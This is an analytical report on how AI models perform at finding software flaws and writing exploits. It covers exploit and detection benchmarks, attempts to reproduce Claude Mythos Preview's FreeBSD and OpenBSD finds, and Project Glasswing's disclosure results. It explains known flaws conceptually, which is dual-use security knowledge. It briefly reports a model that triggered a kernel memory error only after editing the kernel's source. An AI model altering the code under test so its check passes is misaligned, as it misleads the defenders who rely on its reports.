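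### Tests of attack

Large general models have their clearest lead in attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models could get in turning 41 known flaws into working exploits. The flaws were in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and all of V8's usual protections were switched on. Both researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws. Anthropic gave them access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement.

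Each model received the flaw's description and the patch that repaired it, and had 300 turns to write an exploit. Lee and Brumley checked 16 steps, from running the faulty code, through crashing the program, to taking full control of it. Automatic tests confirmed each step, so a model could not score by claiming success. The eight publicly available models often caused crashes but almost never got much further. GPT-5.5 took full control using one flaw, and only in OpenAI's own harness. In the standard harness, Mythos Preview did so with 18 of the 41 flaws.

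That large difference supports the claim that skill at writing difficult exploits has so far come with the most capable general models. Lee and Brumley did not test a small model trained for exploitation, so they cannot rule out that one could also write such exploits. For defenders, the result matters most for repair. Because the models started from a published patch, it shows how much an attacker could do with an N-day before a hospital installs the update. The hospital can reduce that risk by patching faster, which does not require a model that can write the exploit.

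XBOW, which sells automated security testing, also found Mythos Preview to be a major advance. Its evaluation measures how well a model finds flaws that an attacker could use, a skill that helps both attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites when both had only the source code. But XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses because it cost much less.

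The UK AI Security Institute, which sells no security products, tests how well AI models attack simulated company networks. As described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so newer general models are better attackers. But the network had no human defenders, and Astra's typical successful run took over 15 hours, which might have given someone watching a simple monitoring tool time to step in.

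### Finding known flaws in real code

AISLE, a company that sells AI for finding and fixing flaws, built a benchmark on which older tools perform poorly. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests defence using 95 CVEs that the company's own system had discovered in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Ten small or cheap models, most of them general-purpose, searched the files that contained the flaws in four separate passes. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95, or 68%.

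Vlcek, writing for AISLE in *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, reports that the best conventional scanner, Snyk Code, found only 12.1% of the same flaws. This figure needs caution because 12.1% of 95 flaws is about 11.5, so it must rest on some other count or an average, and Simecek and colleagues report no results for conventional scanners. The choice of flaws also favours AI. The eight projects had already been through years of human review, fuzzing and commercial static analysis, so most of the flaws that older tools find easily were gone. Vlcek also cites a 2022 study by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner in which static analysers missed 47% to 80% of real flaws, though they scored near 95% on artificial ones. On that evidence, conventional scanners generally catch far more than 12% of real flaws but still miss many.

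Cheap general models therefore appear to be a real improvement on conventional scanners. But Simecek and colleagues did not use any frontier models to search for flaws, so their results don't show whether cheap models can replace them. They also told the models which files to read, as AISLE did in its earlier attempts to repeat Mythos Preview's finds in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and this removed most of the search. The flaws were already public, so some models may have learned about them in training.

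The results varied greatly by programming language. The best model for JavaScript found all 24 flaws, while the best model for C found only 28 of 45. Of the 11 flaws that no model found when given extra background, nine were in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in C the evidence for a flaw is often spread across many parts of a program, outside the files the model was reading. This gap is serious because old C code runs much of the world's most important software.

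Searching repeatedly and with different models found more flaws. A single pass found on average about two thirds of what four passes found. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by Luna found 65 for $128. This supports the earlier suggestion that a defender may do better with several searches by weaker models than with one by a stronger model, at least when the defender already knows where to look. The models also produced three to four distinct reports for each known flaw they found. Nobody checked the extra reports, some of which may have been real flaws, so the test gives no false-positive rate.

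### A test in which Mythos ranked low

Semgrep, whose static analyser was discussed earlier, published a benchmark that seems to contradict Mythos's reputation. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports how well models found a common kind of access-control flaw. Suppose a hospital's website shows a patient the record numbered 1041. If she can see somebody else's record by changing the number to 1042, the website has this flaw. It causes no crash, so a fuzzer would probably miss it, and an attacker can use it without an elaborate exploit.

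The test measures defence. The models searched four real codebases containing 144 such flaws, which people had confirmed by hand. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 75.0% | $9.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
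| Claude Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws and came 15th of 17 on recall, but it was not tested on the same terms as the other models. Semgrep could run it only in Anthropic's own security harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw, while the other models in the table had a prompt and little else. Semgrep also scored Mythos by a different method. Semgrep sells a competing product, so it has a reason to welcome a poor result for Anthropic's, though it discloses both this interest and the differences in method.

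The result is good evidence that buying access to Mythos doesn't guarantee good defence against a common flaw, but much weaker evidence that Mythos is less capable than GLM 5.2. Claude Opus 5, another general model from Anthropic, found the most flaws, so the table doesn't show that small or open models are better in general. But Luna found almost as many for less than a sixth of the price.

DeepSeek V4 Flash scored so differently on two tests that either score alone would mislead about how useful it is to a defender. It found 62 of AISLE's 95 flaws, second only to Luna, but fewer than one in 14 of Semgrep's. AISLE had pointed it to the right files and allowed it four passes, and the two tests used different kinds of flaws, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

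The harness mattered even more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, and in the worst of them it found fewer flaws than Mythos. The highest recall Semgrep reports for any model in a custom harness was 72.2%, nearly twice what Claude Opus 5 achieved without one. A defender who can't get the newest model may still gain a lot by building better software around an older one.

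## Attempts to repeat a frontier model's finds with smaller models

Within days of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, other researchers began testing whether older and cheaper models could find the same flaws that Mythos Preview had. If they could, defenders might not need Mythos Preview or its successors. Most of the tests used two flaws that Anthropic had described in detail and the software's makers had already patched. The researchers reached opposite conclusions, largely because some gave the models much more help than others did.

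### The two flaws

FreeBSD, an operating system common in servers and storage devices, had a flaw in its file-sharing server for 17 years. When a request arrived, the server rebuilt part of it in a 128-byte buffer. Fixed fields took up 32 bytes, leaving 96 for the sender's credentials. But the server accepted credentials of up to 400 bytes and never checked that they fitted, so as many as 304 bytes could spill into neighbouring memory. This mistake, the same one as in the X-ray program, could give a stranger on the network complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw relatively straightforward.

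The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's network code is harder to see. A computer that receives data over the internet can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. That is normally harmless, but the byte counter wraps back to zero after about 4.3 billion, and OpenBSD's way of comparing two positions gives wrong answers when they are very far apart. An absurd starting position could therefore seem to lie both before a gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to it, and crash. To understand the flaw, a reader has to connect the missing check, the faulty comparison and the empty list.

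Mythos Preview found both flaws in the file-by-file harness described earlier. Anthropic gave it about a paragraph of instructions to find a security flaw in the program and didn't tell it which file or function was flawed. On FreeBSD, it scanned hundreds of files over several hours. The roughly thousand runs on OpenBSD also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic also had to pay for the other runs. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many runs examined the file with the flaw, so outsiders can't calculate how often Mythos Preview finds the flaw when it examines that file.

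### AISLE's test on isolated functions

The most widely quoted attempt came in April 2026 from AISLE, the company behind HoF-Bench. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models only the function that contained each flaw and some background, such as which values came from the network. For OpenBSD, he also told them to consider what happens when the counter wraps around. Each model had one attempt at each question and no tools.

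All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, though Kimi K2, another open-weight model, came close. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort calls this pattern a "jagged frontier" because a model that does well on one security task may fail at another.

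After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in the old code every time, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The usual justification was that the length might be negative, which is impossible for that variable. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

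Three of the six models gave the same verdict on both versions of the code in every run, which weakens the original result. Their correct answers on the old code are little evidence that they could tell it was flawed. Fort acknowledges that the question may have encouraged the models to report a flaw.

### How false reports bury real ones

The X-ray program had ten flaws in 10,000 pieces of code, so a false-positive rate of 1% meant about 100 false reports. A model that catches all ten flaws but also reports two thirds of the sound pieces would produce 6,660 false reports. At half an hour per report, one person would need nearly two years to read them all, compared with a week and a half at 1%. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the reports to be real.

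The two-thirds rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like the flawed one. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model, with about four billion parameters, score functions by how likely they were to be flawed. It scored a flawed function higher than an ordinary sound one 73% of the time, but when the sound functions were repaired versions of flawed ones, that fell to 56%, barely better than chance. Fort's 18 runs also all used a single function, so they can't establish a general rate for any model.

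Even 73% is far too low to rely on a model alone to identify which of 10,000 functions are flawed. De Wachter and colleagues therefore use the scores mainly to choose what to read first. Conventional analysis picks out suspicious functions, the small model ranks them, and stronger coding agents and people check those near the top. On 75 publicly known flaws, this method put the flawed function among the first 25 in its project 21% of the time, 1.4 times as often as random order. The gain is modest, but the ranking takes little compute, and a defender with limited time can use it without trusting any single score.

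### AISLE's scanner for whole codebases

A real search starts without knowing which function is flawed. To show that small models could cope with this, Fort, in *System Over Model*, built nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple harness that sends every file in a codebase through three stages:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it.
2. The model reads the file with that briefing and lists possible flaws, guided by examples of common memory errors.
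3. The model reviews each report sceptically over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for relevant text, before a final review decides which reports to keep.

Nano-analyzer never runs the code, so it lacks the crash test that confirmed Mythos Preview's memory errors.

Fort first tried nano-analyzer on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, running six models three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. The harness's effect was clearest with GPT-OSS-20b. When Fort had asked it directly about the repaired function, it gave a false report all three times. Inside nano-analyzer it gave none, though it now missed the real flaw in one of three runs. These counts cover only that flaw, not anything else the models reported about the file.

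Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of reports that passed the final stage. He used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 reports that the harness rated with the highest confidence. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. All the scans and tests together cost under $100. AISLE has since reported three more FreeBSD flaws, which the security team has confirmed.

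The older memory error is better evidence of small models' ability to find flaws than the Mythos flaw is, because it hadn't been reported before, so nobody could have given the models hints about it. But nobody checked most of the hundreds of reports, so the scan's false-positive rate is unknown. The coding assistants may also have used larger models, in which case the small models did only part of the work.

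Fort also scanned OpenBSD and reported some possible flaws, but he doesn't claim to have found the 27-year-old one. He writes that the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system discovered. Nano-analyzer is meant to be rudimentary, so a better harness might find more of them with the same models.

AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* later claimed that nano-analyzer, run on the full FreeBSD kernel, had reproduced Mythos Preview's find. Fort's reported tests for that flaw used only the file containing it. He argues that this makes no difference because the scanner treats every file separately. That is reasonable for the chance of catching the flaw, but scanning more files still produces more false reports.

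### An independent rerun

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer on a larger part of the code, about 50 files of FreeBSD's network code. The test used two open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b. The researcher sells a course on this kind of work, but published the results and the code so that others could repeat the test.

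At first both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma reported a length check that was not in the code. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw in only one of three review rounds, so the harness discarded the finding. But when the author rescanned the flawed file with Gemma, it found the flaw in all 17 runs. GPT-OSS-20b's repeated reviews kept the finding 11 times out of 14.

Repeating the runs didn't solve the problem of false reports. Gemma's first scan had produced 30 reports that survived every stage. The author read them all and found one real defect, an unrelated mistake that could make the program hang. Thirty reports from 50 files is a far higher rate than Fort's hundreds from 35,000, perhaps because network code looks more suspicious or because the models differ.

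The author then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an outsider could actually reach the suspicious code and control the data it used. This reduced Gemma's 30 reports to five and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to four. In a separate test, the known FreeBSD flaw passed this check all five times. A person still had to check the remaining reports, but the improvement did not require a larger model.

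### Tests in which the models mostly failed

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports much worse results from larger models. The company gave each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and eight attempts to find it. None of the 40 runs on OpenBSD explained the flaw fully, and only one, by Qwen 3.6-plus, came close. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 gave the right flaw as its main finding twice. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven runs, but only after naming a different flaw.

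The models did far better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run. Semgrep concluded that none of the models find the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints", which is fair only if pointing to the right function counts as such a hint. On the OpenBSD function, the models often noticed the missing check and the empty list but usually missed a third element, apparently the wraparound. In his question, Fort had told his models to consider the wraparound.

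David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, ran a stricter test in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three general models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with tools for reading code but no hints. The models found the target flaw in six of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of those successes, including all three of its attempts at the FreeBSD flaw. No model found the OpenBSD flaw or the FFmpeg flaw involving 65,536 slices, despite nine attempts in total at each.

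When Fort gave Kimi K2 the functions, it recognised the FreeBSD flaw and nearly explained the OpenBSD one. In David and Gervais's test, it submitted 21 reports but found none of the targets. They write that models often settled early on a plausible flaw elsewhere in the file. Some of those flaws may have been real, since the test counted only the target. The paper labels one model Claude Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so that model's single success is little evidence of how newer Claude models would perform.

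### A successful replication with public frontier models

Vidoc Security, which sells a tool for finding and fixing flaws, had more success. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company describes using an open-source harness to give Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the file containing the flaw. The model first divided the file into sections, 42 for FreeBSD. A separate copy of the model then examined each section and could consult other files to check possible flaws.

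Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both found a flaw that could make Botan, an encryption library, trust a forged certificate, so their success was not limited to memory errors. They only partly identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another encryption library. In wolfSSL, they found where a check was missing but misunderstood its purpose.

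Vidoc reports that each file cost less than $30 to scan, but not how many false alarms the models raised. Examining 42 sections separately creates 42 chances for a false alarm. Scanning all 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files this way could cost up to about $1 million, so a defender would first have to choose the most promising files, as Anthropic's harness does.

### Why the results disagree

Two of the models were used in several of the tests, so the methods can be compared. The table shows how often each model's answer described the substance of the flaw. In Semgrep's tests on OpenBSD, an answer counted if it included at least two of the three elements of the explanation.

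| Test | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, flawed function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Vidoc, file split into sections | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AISLE's nano-analyzer, whole file | not tested | 3 of 3 | not tested | not tested |

Splitting the file explains much of the difference. The FreeBSD flaw was in a 58-line section of a 1,653-line file. A model that reads the whole file can name some other suspicious line and stop, while a model assigned to those 58 lines has to assess them. Praetorian, a security company that has used AI to search the FreeBSD kernel, says that models miss flaws or report false ones when they have too little context, but can also perform worse when they have too much. Vidoc's method gave each copy of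 the model a small section to concentrate on and let it look elsewhere for context.

Prompts matter too. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three nano-analyzer runs, which didn't split the file, but in only two of eight runs in Semgrep's whole-file test. Nano-analyzer first gave the model a briefing and examples of memory errors, and let it list several possible flaws. Semgrep asked for "the vulnerability" and graded mainly on the first answer. A defender can use a list that ranks the right flaw third if the list is short enough to check.

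The number of runs also affects the result. If a model finds a flaw with probability *p* in one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At GPT-OSS-20b's rate of 11 in 14, at least one of two reviews would keep the flaw about 95% of the time. But more runs also produce more false reports, and they don't help if the model can never detect the flaw. GPT-5.4's three failures on OpenBSD don't prove that it can't find the flaw, because a model that finds a flaw 60% of the time will still miss it three times in a row about 6% of the time.

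Chance is a poor explanation for Opus 4.6's results on OpenBSD, however. The model failed in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole file and succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. If the method had made no difference, the probability that all three successes in the eleven runs were Vidoc's would have been about 1 in 165.

### "The system, not the model"

Fort concludes that the lasting advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". He compares the choice to detective work, in which a large force of merely competent investigators can check every room, while a lone genius must choose which rooms to check and so misses more. The tests are good evidence that the system matters. With a better harness, Opus 4.6 went from never finding the OpenBSD flaw to finding it every time, and Gemma's false reports fell from dozens to a handful.

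But the model also matters. In Vidoc's harness, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw and GPT-5.4 did not. Under David and Gervais's fixed conditions, GPT-5.5 found two of the six target flaws, with five successes in 18 attempts, and Kimi K2 found none. Even a thousand runs will miss the OpenBSD flaw if they all make the same mistake about the wraparound. Cheap, broad searches seem well suited to flaws like the one in FreeBSD, but subtler ones may still need a stronger model.

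Most of the people making these arguments sell something that would benefit from them. AISLE and Vidoc sell systems that can use many different models, so they benefit if the system matters most. Semgrep sells a conventional code scanner and recommends using such tools to narrow the search before using a language model. Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2017 study of how often people rediscover flaws, said Mythos Preview was both real and marketing in an interview listed on Schneier on Security's *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos* (2026). He reportedly relied on AISLE's research and is an adviser to the company, so his support doesn't independently confirm its results. Anthropic benefits if people believe its model is unique.

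In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder objects to these attempts. He recalls that after Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software, became public, security companies rushed to show that their tools could find it. He argues that finding a known flaw means little without the false-positive rate and evidence that the method works on other flaws. This is a good objection to Fort's first test but a weaker one to nano-analyzer, which found new flaws. It also applies to any claim that Mythos Preview is far ahead at finding flaws, because nobody ran it under the same conditions as the other models in these tests.

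### Specialised training and exploits

Small general models can do much of the work of detecting straightforward memory errors if a good harness selects what they read and filters what they report. AISLE's article calls this a victory for "specialized AI systems", but the harness is the specialised part. GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma are general models given a narrow task, so their success is not evidence that a model trained only on security data would do as well.

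The tests also provide little evidence about building exploits, where ExploitBench found Mythos Preview furthest ahead. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this ability concerned Anthropic most. Fort asked his models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but he never had them build or run anything. He accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models, but argues that defenders need to exploit flaws less often than they need to find and fix them.

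Exploits have one important use in defence, which is to prove that a flaw is real. Semgrep's founder considers this the biggest advance in Mythos Preview, since it lets the model discard its own false reports. For memory errors, a defender with a weaker model can often get similar proof from an input that crashes the program under AddressSanitizer. The test has to run on a copy of the program that the model cannot edit. Praetorian describes a model that triggered a memory error in the FreeBSD kernel only after changing the kernel's source code.

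## What defenders achieved with these systems on real software

Finding a flaw with AI makes nobody safer until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The largest trial of that whole process is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026. Its results seem to conflict. Large companies disclosed far more flaws than before and fixed reported flaws just as quickly, while open-source projects have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

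### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April with eleven other launch partners. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. They received the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 organisations that it did not name. It promised free use of the model worth up to $100 million and pledged another $4 million to open-source security groups. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

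Anthropic reported the first results in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May. The partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One partner bank used the model to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

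Mozilla's result is the most relevant to whether defenders needed Mythos Preview, because two general models searched the same product. But the comparison was not controlled. Anthropic does not say whether the two searches were equally long or used the same harness, and Mozilla's engineers may have learned from the first.

### How Cloudflare organised its search

Cloudflare scanned more than 50 of its own code repositories and found that one copy of the model working alone was too slow and unfocused. Its engineers built a harness with eight stages. A third-party summary, sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026), lists them as recon, hunt, validate, gapfill, dedupe, trace, feedback and report.

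Most of the searching happens in the hunting stage. About 50 agents work at once, each with a narrow task and a handful of helpers, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare Vulnerability Discovery Harness*. In the X-ray program, one agent might examine only how the code handles an image's length, and another only how it handles patients' names. An agent that suspects a flaw can write a small attack, compile it and run it in a separate directory.

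At the validation stage, a second agent tries to refute the finding. It uses a different prompt and model, and it cannot report findings of its own. The tracing stage then checks whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. Cloudflare found that the model reasoned better when it considered separately whether the code was faulty and whether an outsider could reach it. The other stages survey the code beforehand, return to parts that the hunters skipped, merge duplicate reports, and pass on what was learned.

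Cloudflare also ran other frontier models through this harness, which makes its test one of the few direct comparisons of models on a company's real software. Cloudflare says the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" and sometimes reasoned better than its engineers expected. But they tended to stop after describing an interesting bug, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview also produced fewer speculative findings and clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, so people needed less time to decide whether to fix or dismiss each report.

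A defender can break such a chain by fixing any one of its bugs, without building the exploit. But companies leave many minor bugs unfixed because more urgent ones keep arriving. Being able to build chains therefore helps defenders most in triage, because it shows which minor bugs deserve attention. Cloudflare doesn't say how many bugs only Mythos Preview found, so its account supports an advantage but doesn't show how large it was.

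In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Cloudflare's experience fits a milder claim, that the gap between the models is smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Schneier, who advises AISLE, also complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it would not document.

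### Companies with access compared with companies without it

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public records instead of Anthropic's figures. He collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, worked out whose products each one affected, and compared 13 Glasswing members (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with firms that had no access.

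Counting disclosures before and after April would not be enough, because they might have risen anyway. Mosk therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms with access go from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while firms without access go from 10 to 15. The second group grew by half. If the first group would also have grown by half without the model, it would have reached 45, so access doubled its disclosures. Mosk's version, where N is the number of flaws that a firm discloses in a month, is roughly:

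log(1 + N) = the firm's usual level + that month's change for all firms + β × access

Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth that comes with access.

The method needs a comparison group that never had the model. Mosk chose Chinese firms because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models since September 2025, whereas some large Western companies may have joined Glasswing in June without Anthropic naming them. The group of 267 includes Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. They make broadly similar products to the Glasswing firms, and a similar share of their earlier flaws were memory errors (41%, compared with 33% for the Glasswing firms). Adding Russian firms contributed only ten more flaws and didn't change the result.

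He estimates β at 0.784, which means firms with access disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws (e^0.784) as they otherwise would have, or about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those of other flaws, including memory errors, which a crash can confirm.

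Several checks support the estimate. The two groups showed no clear difference in trend before the launch, and Mosk found no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. The effect also remained whichever Glasswing firm he left out.

Mosk finds a much smaller effect, about 40%, when using 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison. This comparison has to stop in May, before the programme expanded, so it covers only the first two months of access. Against Chinese firms, the effect in those two months was about 27% and 68%, which is consistent with 40%, so the smaller estimate doesn't show that the Chinese comparison exaggerates the effect. Most of the growth came later, when there was no longer a reliable Western comparison group.

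The sources of the reports make it harder to credit the whole rise to Mythos Preview. The firms' own teams published about eight times as many flaws as before, but they account for only about a third of the increase, or two fifths on a looser count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited flaw in 2024. Some of these outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Publicly available models may have helped many of them, in which case part of the increase is evidence of what those models can do instead.

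### Whether companies kept up, and whether attackers lost ground

Mosk tested whether programmers could keep up with the new discoveries by checking whether repairs had slowed. The test used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' findings to software makers and records when each maker ships a fix. Relative to other makers, Glasswing firms took no longer to ship fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also delivered fixes as quickly as before.

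These figures are reassuring, but they cover only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed, not those still waiting for a programmer. Mosk points out that the 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is loose because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners, and flaws in a company's private systems may never get a public number. Still, it suggests that many flaws could be waiting for repair without slowing the repairs that Mosk can see.

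Mosk's best-known result is that the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds after the launch, relative to Chinese firms. That share had been 1.4% before the launch. It fell because the firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. In his comparison with the large non-Chinese firms, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed each month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

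He calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established" because it rests on few firms and few exploited flaws. In the main comparison, attackers had used only eight Chinese flaws within three months. The finding that the number did not change is also imprecise and rules out only large changes, such as a doubling of attacks.

Still, the result is evidence against the fear that publishing so many flaws would give attackers new weapons. Open Source Security (2026), a podcast, reports a similar pattern from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of the year, with many more CVEs but no growth in the number that attackers exploited. Nobody has yet shown that Glasswing prevented attacks. Mosk expects any such benefit to come late, because the zero-days that attackers used between April and September mostly predated the launch.

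The programme may also have helped software that its members didn't work on. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' products. They seem to have moved to software where they faced less competition. But part of the 57% fall may continue an earlier trend.

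Mosk compares Mythos Preview with weaker AI rather than with no AI, which is the most important limit for the dispute over general AI. Chinese firms could use their country's own models, and the best of these, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. This is close to the comparison the dispute needs, since it estimates what a frontier model adds to what defenders already have. But Mosk cannot see how intensively the Chinese firms used their models or whether users installed the repairs. Glasswing members also received free credits, shared tools and strong encouragement to search their code, which may explain some of the effect.

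### What happened to Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Anthropic has meanwhile run its own search of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
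| Reported to projects after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to projects without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by the projects | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted far fewer fixes. He used Anthropic's ledger, which has one entry for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Garrity removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries from the 7,349 in the ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 of the remaining 5,276 entries as fixed, which is 4% of those entries and 0.6% of all the candidates.

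Poireault describes the 5,276 as validated, but projects received many of them unreviewed. The 0.6% is too harsh because it counts unreported flaws, which maintainers cannot fix. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that projects have patched. Garrity's figures imply 5,083 reported findings, nearly the same as Anthropic's 5,087, so the two sources differ only on how many have been fixed. Projects have fixed 4% of the reported flaws according to the ledger and 12% according to the dashboard.

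The gap between the ledger's and the dashboard's counts of fixes is growing. When Garrity (2026) wrote *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* in September, the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. By November the ledger had gained 15 and the dashboard 208, so Garrity's conclusion that fixes have stalled depends on using the ledger. Anthropic says that projects often patch a flaw without publishing an advisory, and that it tries to include these cases in the dashboard. Outsiders cannot easily check the dashboard's higher figure, because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends. Even by the dashboard's count, projects patched about 200 flaws in the two months in which the models produced nearly 12,000 new candidates.

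### How many of the reports were right

The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, a far better result than the small models achieved on the repaired FreeBSD code. Reviewers began with the findings that looked most serious, so the share that are real may be lower among the rest. The 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and bugs that a project will not fix because no attacker could reach them.

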